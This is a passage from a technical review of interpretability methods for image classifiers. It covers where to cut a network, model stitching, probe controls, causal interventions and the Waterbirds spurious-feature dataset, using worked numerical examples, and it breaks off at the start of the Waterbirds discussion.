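More classes, larger images and *augmentation* (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images) reduced the effect. Augmentation alone raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. In one VGG-style network, the tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 with training images 32 pixels wide, but only layers 13 to 16 with images 224 pixels wide. Masarczyk and colleagues had attributed the tunnel mainly to networks having far more parameters than the task needs, but Harun and colleagues found that this was a minor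 factor.

They also found no tunnel in widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, except ResNet-50. That exception makes it hard to settle on a single definition of the boundary, because in Alain and Bengio's curve for a ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet classes still rose from 61% to 69% at the last block, without a plateau. A network can keep getting better at its own classes while its features get worse for other images. In the VGG-style network with small images, accuracy on other collections started to fall at layer 9, but a probe for the training classes didn't reach 95% of final accuracy until layer 14.

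Studies of transformers give similar results. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed pretrained vision transformers on a range of image collections. They concluded that deeper layers did worse mainly because the new images differed from the pretraining images. According to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), the best layer to probe is earlier when this difference is larger.

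*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports that several models trained without labels, including MAE, which learns to fill in missing parts of pictures, also give their best probe accuracy before their last layer. Compression towards class labels therefore can't be the whole explanation. Plausibly, the last layers adapt to whatever the training objective rewards.

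### When only the class label is left

Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of compression, *neural collapse*, in 2020. As training continues, the feature vectors of the training images in each class converge on their mean. Each class mean, measured from the overall mean, also lines up with the head's weights for that class.

If the collapse were complete, cutting the network before its last layer would show almost nothing except the label. Suppose every zebra photograph gave exactly the feature vector (4, 0, 1). Photographs of a zebra on grass and a zebra on sand would then have identical features, as would front and side views. The logit would break down into the same terms for every zebra photograph. NMF on these photographs would need only one concept, the class mean, to reconstruct every image's features perfectly.

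A probe could still appear to find other properties. If 90% of the zebras stand on grass and 90% of the camels stand on sand, a probe trained to detect grass can be right 90% of the time just by identifying the animal. It would fail on every camel in a meadow. So before concluding that a late layer represents the background, a researcher has to test the probe on images from a single class, where identifying the animal doesn't help predict the background.

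The alignment with the head's weights makes the problem worse, because the weights then contain no information beyond the class means. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured angles of about 60 degrees between the rows of weights and the features, but this doesn't contradict the alignment, because they didn't subtract the overall average from the features first.

Complete collapse is a limit, and ordinary training may stop well short of it. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tracked a standard measure of it,

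NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_within Σ_between⁺),

where K is the number of classes. Σ_within describes how much features vary inside a class, Σ_between describes how much the class means differ, and ⁺ marks a form of matrix inverse. The measure goes to zero as the classes collapse. They found no strong evidence of collapse during the usual length of training on four benchmarks, two with photographs and two with text. NC₁ did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of steps.

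The feature vectors for the photographs came from a ResNet-50 and had 100,352 numbers each. This is 7 × 7 × 2,048, the size of the grid before average pooling, so the result may not carry over exactly to the 2,048 numbers that the head receives. It still shows that we should not assume collapse in a trained network. Correcting a reliance on misleading cues by retraining the last layer also depends on information beyond the label reaching that layer.

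### Layers that work only together

A probe measures how well a new classifier can use the features at a layer, but the rest of the original network may use them better. Yosinski and colleagues found this when they split trained networks and retrained one part.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network to 62.5% accuracy on 500 ImageNet classes. They then kept the first n layers fixed, gave the remaining layers new random weights and trained those on the same classes. The original later layers had worked well with these features, so good weights existed and training only had to find them again.

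For n = 1 and n = 2, the new network did as well as the original. It did worse for n = 3 to 6, especially at 4 and 5, but had nearly recovered by 6 and 7. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had *co-adapted*, meaning that they had developed together during training and the later ones couldn't be relearned on their own. When the early layers were also free to change, the drop in performance disappeared.

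"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" reports an experiment in which the first n layers of a network trained on 500 ImageNet classes were moved to a network for the other 500. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. For layers 3 to 5, most of the drop in accuracy came from separating co-adapted layers. For layers 6 and 7, the drop came mainly from features that were too specific to the original classes.

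These results limit what a researcher can learn by training a new head in the middle of a network. If accuracy is low, the features may lack the necessary information, or training may have failed to find a head as good as the original. This problem is much smaller at the last cut, because training a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, with no false minima where the search can get stuck.

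*Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2020) also looked for the best place to split a network in order to combine its extractor with another network's head. Accuracy fell slightly as the split moved later, up to the first block of the third stage, and considerably after that. This suggests that late features are specific to the network that produced them, at least when researchers exchange parts directly.

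### Joining two networks

*Model stitching* allows a small adjustment between the parts. Suppose that two trained networks are f₁ = h₁ ∘ g₁ and f₂ = h₂ ∘ g₂, both cut at the same layer. The stitched network is

h₂(s(g₁(x))),

where s, the stitch, is a simple function that turns the features of the first network into something the second can use. For convolutional networks, s is usually a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the channel values in every cell. The researcher freezes g₁ and h₂ and trains only s, on labelled images. The *stitching penalty* is the error of the stitched network minus the error of f₂.

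A linear stitch can undo a reordering or linear mixing of the units, so two networks that look unrelated when compared unit by unit can still be stitched together.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) found that the early layers of one good network work well with the later layers of another. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, stitching them at any layer added at most about 3 percentage points of error on CIFAR-10. Stitching the early layers of a ResNet-50 trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels added at most 5 points. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

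As a control, they stitched an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitch alone couldn't explain the results for trained networks. They concluded that successful networks learn similar features, and that networks with very different features would fail this test.

If that were right, a researcher who had worked out what g₁ responds to could stitch g₁ to h₂ and, if the penalty was low, expect much the same explanation to hold for g₂.

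### Different cues, same accuracy

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks that they knew relied on different things. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained one network to name the digit while the colours were random, and another to name the colour while the digits were random. They then trained a stitch from the colour network to the digit network, on images where each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

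The colour network might have passed on some information about shapes without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched it to a network trained on grey digits. They also trained and tested the stitch on plain patches, so none of those images contained digits. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own digits.

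A small example shows how a linear stitch can do this. Suppose the colour network gives (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for green, and the digit network's head labels (2, 1) as "0" and (−1, 3) as "1". The stitch

s(z) = z₁ (2, 1) + z₂ (−1, 3)

sends red to the first vector and green to the second. The head then labels red "0" and green "1", although nothing in the picture looks like either digit. As long as the class centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send them anywhere.

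Smith and colleagues explain their results the same way, arguing that stitching works when the features form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. In one test, they replaced the first network with random noise, grouped around one random centre for each class. When they stitched this noise to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 4.8% at the earliest cut and 100% at the last three, compared with 76.1% for the original network on real photographs. In another test, they stitched features from an ImageNet network to the head of a network trained on recordings of birdsong. The stitched network sorted ten ImageNet classes with 88.4% accuracy at the last cut, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on birds.

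A successful stitch is weakest as evidence near the end of the network, where explanations usually divide it, because the later layers pull the classes apart. Success there shows that both networks separate the classes, but not whether they use colour, shape or something else to do so. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because the features may be incompatible or training may not have found a good stitch.

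### Stricter ways to stitch

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already reported a troubling result in *Model Stitching* before these experiments. When they stitched small ResNets at layers that didn't correspond, late layers of one network could replace much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was producing unusual features that happened to give the right label, but their test of this was inconclusive.

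Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for it. They trained detectors to recognise features that the second network doesn't normally produce. These detectors could usually tell the stitched features from the normal ones, often perfectly, even when the stitched network was very accurate.

Their alternative is *direct matching*. It ignores the labels and chooses s to bring the features themselves as close together as possible:

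minimise the average of ‖s(g₁(x)) − g₂(x)‖.

Balogh and Jelasity compared the two methods on an easy test, which was to find the layer of a network most similar to a given layer of the same network. The answer should always be the layer itself. Direct matching was right every time, while stitches trained on labels were right 64% of the time for ResNet-18 and 24% for a small vision transformer. The researchers also tested whether the methods could find corresponding layers in two ResNet-18s with different starting weights. Judged by the distance left after matching, direct matching found the right layer 92.5% of the time, compared with 35% for stitches trained on labels. Direct matching was much less reliable for the transformers, finding the right layer only 25% of the time.

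Direct matching still can't separate two cues that always occur together. If every "0" is on a red background, a stitch can predict the features for "0" from the features for red, and the two sets of features will match closely.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, deal with this by changing the training images. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels to get an image x′ for which g₁(x′) almost equals g₁(x). The first network then represents the two images almost identically, though they may differ in everything that g₁ discards. The researchers train the stitch to reproduce the second network's response to x′, then test it on real images.

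Suppose g₁ responds only to colour and f₂ relies on shape. The noise image x′ has the right colour but no recognisable digit, so f₂ gives a meaningless response to it, and the stitch learns that response. For the real image x, the stitch receives almost the same features and gives the same meaningless response, which disagrees with f₂'s response to x. If both networks relied on shape, x′ would have to preserve the shape and the responses would agree. The stitch's training target has to be f₂'s own response, because the original label would not reveal that the networks rely on different features.

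They tried this on a network that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images with the help of an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. Its late layers appeared highly similar to those of a normal CIFAR-10 network under ordinary stitching, including direct matching. With the new images, the agreement between the stitched network and the normal one quickly fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their starting weights kept much more of their agreement.

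This is a clear improvement when the researchers know the cues in advance. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard of similarity exists, so they can't check whether the score is right for two ordinary networks. They also tested only image classifiers.

### Reporting the choice of layer

None of these experiments finds a boundary that stays the same when the data, the network or the measure changes. The researcher therefore has to choose where to cut, and the explanation describes the features at that cut. A late cut gives a head that people can follow, but the features there may have lost much of what distinguishes one zebra photograph from another. An earlier cut keeps more information about the image but leaves more of the network unexplained in h.

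A paper that explains a classifier should state exactly where it cuts the network and which set of weights it uses. "The last layer" of a ResNet-50 could mean the 7 × 7 grid of features or the 2,048 averages taken over that grid. In vision transformers, the position inside a block also matters. When the new images were very different from the pretraining images, Odonnat and colleagues got the best probe results from inside the feedforward part of a block, but when the images were similar, they got the best results from the normalised output of self-attention.

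Researchers should also explain how they chose the layer. If they tried several and kept the one with the most convincing concepts, they should say so, because some layer may give convincing results by chance. Choosing the layer on one set of images and testing the explanation on another would reduce this risk. Repeating the analysis one or two blocks earlier would show whether the explanation depends on the exact layer chosen.

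For a late layer, readers also need to know how much the features vary within a class on the images the explanation uses. If they hardly vary, a concept found there may be little more than the class under another name. If the researchers trained a new head, probe or stitch, they should report its training data and compare its predictions with those of the original network image by image, because networks can be equally accurate for completely different reasons, as the colour and digit networks show.

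## Encoded, decodable and used

The fourth premise behind the split was that the classifier depends on what a researcher finds in the named layer. Naming the layer doesn't establish this. To test the premise, we have to separate three properties, which Su and Zhang (2026) define in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*. Let m be a fact about the image, such as whether the animal in it has stripes.

- m is *encoded* in z if knowing z changes the odds of m for at least some images. Formally, the mutual information I(z; m) is above zero.
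- m is *decodable* by a stated family of readers, such as linear probes, if some reader in the family predicts m from z with an average error below a stated tolerance.
- m is *used* if changing it changes the output. Su and Zhang change m in the scene itself. To study the head alone, a researcher replaces z with a vector z′ that differs only in m, and checks whether h(z′) differs from h(z).

### Why one property doesn't guarantee the next

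A given probe may be unable to decode a property that the features encode. In the earlier example about regions, the features determine the property exactly, but no linear probe can separate images at (3, 0) and (0, 3) from images at (0, 0) and (3, 3). A probe with one hidden layer can classify them all correctly.

Su and Zhang give an example where a stronger reader doesn't help. Suppose m follows a bell curve around zero and the only feature is z = m², which gives the size of m but not its sign. Both signs are equally likely, so the guess for m with the smallest average squared error is 0 whatever z is, the same as without z.

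A decodable property may have no effect on the decision. Let z = (s, c), where s measures shape and c measures colour, and let the head have weights (1, 0). The logit is

1 · s + 0 · c = s.

An image with z = (2, 5) has a logit of 2, and changing the 5 to −5 leaves the logit at 2. A probe with weights (0, 1) still recovers c exactly from every image. If most of the round objects in a collection are red, c will also predict the logit well, but only because shape and colour are correlated in that collection.

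Whether a property counts as used also depends on the output we measure, because a property can affect the logits without changing the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to vision-language models and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The logits for "yes" and "no" contained mostly information that could alter the answer, such as how noisy the picture was. But linear probes on a longer list of top logits could also predict the sphere's material and size, which the question hadn't mentioned.

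It matters, too, where in the network we look. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, measure decodability in bits:

I_u(z; m) = H(m) − L,

where H(m) is the uncertainty about m before anyone looks at z, and L is the probe's average cross-entropy on new data. For a property present in half of the images, H(m) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits extracts 0.8 bits. This quantity is a lower bound on the mutual information. Unlike mutual information, it can grow from one layer to the next, as probe accuracy does.

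In one experiment, small networks learned a task with a red and green checkerboard and two targets, one red and one green, randomly assigned to the left and right. The correct answer is the side of the target that matches the board's dominant colour. After training, the last layer of one network had about 1 bit of usable information about the side and almost none about the dominant colour, even though changing that colour reverses the correct answer if the targets stay in place. The network had already combined the colour with the target positions and then discarded the colour. So a decision can depend on a property of the picture even when a probe finds no trace of that property in z.

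### An extractor that discards nothing

Many researchers assumed that a good classifier must progressively throw away irrelevant detail. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built one whose convolutional part throws away nothing at all. Each block divides its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

(a, b) → (b, a + F(b)),

where F is a stack of convolutions and ReLUs. To undo the block, one takes b from the first half of the output and subtracts F(b) from the second half to get a. This works even when F itself has no inverse. With F(b) = b², the pair (3, 2) becomes (2, 7), and 7 − 2² gives back the 3. Where an ordinary network shrinks its grids by skipping or pooling positions, i-RevNet moves neighbouring values into separate channels, so that every number survives.

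Running the network backwards from its last convolutional layer recovered ImageNet pictures with an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The fully invertible version misclassified 26.7% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. A second version, which adds channels of zeros at the start to make the layers wider, matched the ResNet's 24.7% but had 181 million parameters, compared with the ResNet's 26 million.

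At that layer, i-RevNet encodes every property of the picture, down to the colour of each pixel. It is therefore true that the network encodes the background, but this doesn't explain how it classifies. The network selects information afterwards, when it averages each channel over the grid, applies a ReLU and multiplies by the head's weights. In the invertible version, averaging alone reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072. For g to be invertible, it must therefore end before the averaging, and h must include the averaging and everything after it.

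i-RevNet also separates information from ease of reading. Jacobsen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on averaged features from each depth, using 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose with depth, much as it did in a ResNet, although no layer had more information about the picture than the one before. By the end, keeping only the 200 or so directions of greatest variance was enough to classify about as well as with all of them.

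Even if a network has an exact inverse, some details of the image can be hard to decode from its features in practice. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the features respond to small changes in a typical image. About 1,000 of the 150,528 directions of change accounted for 80% of the total squared response. Many other changes barely affect the features. The inverse can recover them because it is computed from the network's weights, but a probe trained on examples would have to distinguish them from much larger variation.

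### Which way the stem faces

Kvinge and colleagues found that a simple classifier struggles to tell from an ordinary network's features whether a fruit's stem faces the camera, which people see at once. They passed Fruits 360, a collection of fruit photographed from various angles, through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In a two-dimensional plot of the feature vectors, the photographs formed clear clusters by type of fruit, but those with the stem facing the camera grouped together only within small neighbourhoods.

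Their test of the stem property needs just six labelled examples:

1. Pick three photographs at random in which the stem faces the camera and three in which it doesn't.
2. Average the feature vectors of each set of three to get two prototypes, γ_s and γ_n.
3. Give every other photograph the label of the nearer prototype.
4. Repeat with new random picks and average the accuracy.

To see which fruits cause the trouble, Kvinge and colleagues took many combinations of fruit types, left out one type at a time, and recorded which removal changed the score most. The types most often responsible were Tomato 2, Apple Pink Lady, Apple Red 2 and Pear Red 1. The tomato's stem end is fairly inconspicuous, but the Pink Lady has a visible stem, and they say it isn't clear why the network has difficulty with it. A fruit can also be on this list because of its effect on others, since two red fruits might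 be confusing together even if each is easy alone.

The test can't show whether the information is missing from the features or only hard for this classifier to use. Suppose that unit 1 is 10 for apples and 0 for pears, and unit 2 is 1 if the stem faces the camera and 0 otherwise. The random picks are two apples and a pear for "stem", and one apple and two pears for "no stem". Averaging each group gives the prototypes (6.7, 1) and (3.3, 0).

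| Photograph | Features | Distance to γ_s | Distance to γ_n | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, stem | (10, 1) | 3.3 | 6.7 | stem |
| Apple, no stem | (10, 0) | 3.5 | 6.7 | stem (wrong) |
| Pear, stem | (0, 1) | 6.7 | 3.5 | no stem (wrong) |
| Pear, no stem | (0, 0) | 6.7 | 3.3 | no stem |

The test scores 50%, no better than guessing, although unit 2 encodes the answer without error and a linear probe with weights (0, 1) would score 100%. The test fails because the large difference between apples and pears outweighs the small difference between stem and no stem. This kind of failure is likely when features cluster strongly by fruit.

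The local grouping in the plot suggests that at least some of the information is there. This is weak evidence, since two photographs of one apple from almost the same angle are nearly the same picture. A better test would be to train a linear probe on many labelled photographs and evaluate it on varieties left out of its training, then try a probe with a hidden layer. If both probes failed, the researcher could move the cut to an earlier layer to see whether the information is present there and lost later.

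A probe can fail because the information is missing, because the probe is too weak to read it, or because there is too little data. Su and Zhang encountered the third problem with a benchmark that asks what a drone in a video intends to do. They tested whether image features contained the speed at which the drone approaches or recedes, and the best correlation between a probe's predictions and the true speed was 0.080. This result reveals almost nothing about the network, because the data included so few independent flight programs that the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.599 or more. They confirmed this limit by adding artificial signals of known strength to the features.

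### What training strengthens and weakens

Probes can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of large letters built out of small copies of another letter. Linear probes on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time (chance is 4.3%). The figure was about 25% for an untrained ResNet-50. Above-chance accuracy on a trained network may therefore not come from training at all, so the same network with random weights is a useful baseline.

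They then trained networks to name either the shape, texture or colour of objects in pictures where the three varied independently. Training made the target property easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly. The other two properties became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but a probe could usually still decode them above the chance level of 14.3%, even though the task did not require them.

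When two properties predicted the label equally well, colour was easier to decode from the trained networks than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less decodable property harder to decode than it had been before, even though that property predicted the label perfectly.

Hermann and Lampinen found that a small network relied more on an easy property of its input than on a harder one that predicted the label better. They trained it on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property, which one linear layer can compute from half of the list, matched the label 80% of the time. The harder one, which needs at least one hidden layer, matched it 90% of the time. They tested the network's reliance on each property with lists where the other no longer predicted the label, so the result is evidence of use as well as decodability.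 Probes could also read single entries of the list with about 80% accuracy, even when those entries had no bearing on the label.

The result of a probe can also depend on when training stops. Kleinman and colleagues numbered the ten CIFAR-10 classes and trained a ResNet-18 to classify images only by whether their class number was odd or even. Early in training, usable information about the exact class increased, even though training used only the odd/even labels. The network lost this information around the hundredth pass through the data.

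### A feature in use that a plot doesn't show

So far, the error has been to find a property in the features and wrongly conclude that the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe the opposite error, which is to overlook a property that the network does use. They trained a network to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input, one depending on an easy linear property and the other on a hard nonlinear property. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in the last layer before the outputs, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance of the features and the hard one only around 5%.

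Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the top components, the inputs clustered clearly by the easy property, and the hard one had no visible influence. Anyone relying on the plot would have missed that the network also computes the hard property.

A feature's variance is a poor guide to how much the network uses it, because the head can multiply a small feature by a large weight. Suppose a and b are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let z = (3a, b). The first unit has 90% of the variance. If one output has weights (1, 0) and the other has weights (0, 3), their logits are 3a and 3b, so the network depends equally on both properties. A summary that keeps only the main component preserves 90% of the variance but loses b, so the second output is no better than chance.

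Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two main causes. Networks usually learn easy properties first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training on the hard property first reduced the imbalance. A network can also compute a nonlinear property in several ways and may mix them, which spreads the property over many directions.

Comparisons between networks have the same bias. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Ignoring variance doesn't fix this, because most directions in such a layer have no effect on the two outputs.

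Lampinen and colleagues use *homomorphic encryption* to illustrate that a system can compute with information that no simple decoder can recover. This kind of encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the encrypted result decrypts to the correct answer. The computer uses every intermediate value, yet those values look meaningless to anyone without the key. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that networks encrypt their features.

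### Control tasks for probes

A positive probe result can also mislead, because a flexible probe with enough training data can learn an answer that the features don't make easy to find. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by training the probe on a second, meaningless task.

They used probes on ELMo, a language model, to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always get label 17. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

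| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

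*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model for that task just memorises each word's label. Subtracting one score from the other therefore compares two different kinds of task.

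More recent controls test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning into another run will work. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

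A similar control would help with the fruit photographs if some varieties show their stems more often than others, because a probe could then score well by identifying the variety. Shuffling the stem labels within each variety would preserve the link between variety and label but remove any other link between photograph and label. A probe trained on the real labels would therefore have to outperform one trained on the shuffled labels to show that it detects the stem itself.

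Even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two reasons: the probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property, and later layers may never use what the probe detects. No control on the probe can fully rule out either possibility.

### Tests that change the features

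A test of use has to change the features and run the rest of the network. There are three common ways to do it.

- *Ablation* sets a unit, a channel or a concept to zero or to its average value.
- *Erasing a direction* removes everything along v, a direction of length 1, using z′ = z − (v · z)v.
- *Activation patching* copies part of the features from one image's run into another's. If the output moves towards that of the first image, the copied part affects the decision.

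With a linear head, a researcher can calculate the effect in advance from the weights. With an earlier cut, the effect depends on the image, and the researcher has to measure it in an experiment.

The choice of direction matters even with a linear head. In the earlier stripes example, where the class had weights (1, 2), TCAV gave the wrong sign because it used the best detector's direction, (1, −1). Erasing that direction gives the wrong sign too. An image with one unit of stripes and two of brightness has z = (3, 2) and a logit of 7. Removing the stripes gives (2, 2) and lowers the logit to 6, but erasing the detector's direction gives (2.5, 2.5) and raises it to 7.5.

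Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a related problem in a language model. They started from a probe that detects whether a statement is true, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features. The features that aligned best with the probe's direction didn't necessarily drive the model's behaviour. By adding statistics on how the features activate, they identified many more of the features that did, but they still needed interventions to separate these from the rest.

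Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with patching in a vision transformer. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles on a plain background, which it did with 100% accuracy on new images. In a typical experiment, one image contained objects A and B and the other only A. They copied the token for A from the first run into the second. Doing this in the middle layers raised the predicted count from 1 to 2, even though A was present in both images.

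So the tokens for single objects affect the count at that stage, though linear probes recovered it poorly from them. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the prediction. Probes also recovered the count from the class token, which feeds the classifier head, with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

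The architecture partly explains this, because after the last round of self-attention, the contents of an object token can no longer reach the class token. In the middle layers, with three objects, copying a single token raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which suggests that the token contains a rough trace of the count and not the number itself. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all using one network and one artificial task.

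*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, a language-model paper from November 2026, reports a similar mismatch. A probe on a single direction in Chameleon-7B could distinguish spatial problems from logical ones throughout the first sixteen layers, but interventions had their effect around one of those layers. The probe narrowed the search for that layer but couldn't identify it or predict whether an intervention would work.

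### How these tests go wrong

One fault of causal interventions is that the altered features may be unlike any that a real image produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a class's feature vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. The paper reports similar departures in practice with three popular methods.

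Such a vector can switch on parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which four features feed three ReLU units, and a positive total means class A. Its third unit computes

ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄).

The natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is zero for all four. A researcher who wants to turn B into A might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B input. The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network labels A. The label changes entirely because of the third unit, since the other two are zero for this vector. The third unit plays no part in recognising real examples of A, so the researcher has not found what makes something an A, even though the experiment seems to confirm it.

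A change can also leave the output the same on the images tested but alter it on others. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how much the altered features differ from natural ones and testing the change in varied contexts. They added a penalty that keeps altered features close to natural ones, which reduced the differences in a language model without making the interventions less accurate. But they warn that even small differences can activate hidden pathways.

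At the last cut of ResNet-50, there is no later ReLU to switch on, so this failure can't occur. Setting a unit to zero may still produce activations that no real image would. If the unit is above 2 in every photograph, the drop in the logit is calculated correctly, but for an input the classifier never receives. Replacing the value with one from another photograph gives a more relevant result, although the combination of unit values may still be unnatural.

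A second fault is that the network may have a backup. Suppose two units, a and b, both respond to stripes, and the later layers compute

a + ReLU(b − a),

which equals the larger of the two when neither is negative. With a = b = 1, the result is 1. It stays 1 if a researcher sets a to zero, and also if the researcher sets only b to zero. Tested one at a time, both units look unused, but removing both brings the result down to 0. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a language-model study by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated after the researchers removed attention heads, by an amount that varied from input to input.

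Strong interventions can mislead in the other direction. Lampinen and colleagues note that a large change to one feature may overwhelm the contributions of others, so that feature looks like the only cause. They add that researchers usually use regression, clustering or principal components to choose what to intervene on. If those methods miss a low-variance feature, nobody will test it, and the experiments will confirm an incomplete list of features.

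### What researchers now expect as evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches kinds of evidence to the claims they support. A probe supports the claim that a property is decodable at a layer. An intervention supports the claim that changing something at that layer changes the output, on average, for the inputs and type of change tested. A claim about one case, such as that the network would not have labelled this astronaut a shovel without the ski pants, requires knowing what the network would have done with the same image under a different change. Joshi and colleagues say that much of the literature makes stronger claims than its evidence supports.

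A researcher can edit the features of a single image and run the head again, but it is hard to know that the edit removed information about ski pants and nothing else. Checking this takes images where that property varies while everything around it stays the same.

Hu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, ask for a further step after a successful intervention, because showing that a component affects the output establishes its relevance but not its role. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream. Similarly, ablating a unit can lower a logit because later layers depend on the unit's usual activation, regardless of what it represents.

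They recommend stating what the component is supposed to do and deriving predictions that could fail, including predictions about what should stay the same. For the astronaut, someone who believes that a direction represents ski pants could predict that lowering it reduces the lead of "shovel" over the runner-up. They could also predict that photographs of skiers lose about as much of that direction when an editor changes only the trousers, and that white sheets and bandages don't activate it. The first prediction tests whether the network uses the direction, and checking it takes a few lines of arithmetic with a linear head. The other two test whether "ski pants" is the right name for the direction, and they require new pictures.

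## When the classifier relies on background and other spurious cues

A *core feature* is a property that defines the class, such as the shape of a duck. A *spurious feature* only happens to accompany the class in the training data, such as the water behind the duck. To study classifiers that rely on spurious features, several groups have built datasets in which they control one property of each picture. When a network relies on a spurious feature, the split into g and h helps us distinguish two possible causes. The feature vector may lack the core feature, or the head may give it too little weight.

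### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background:

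| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these images correctly but get every image wrong in two of the four groups, where a group is a combination of class and background. Average accuracy can hide this failure, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the network's lowest accuracy on any group. In the test set, half of each class is on land and half on water.

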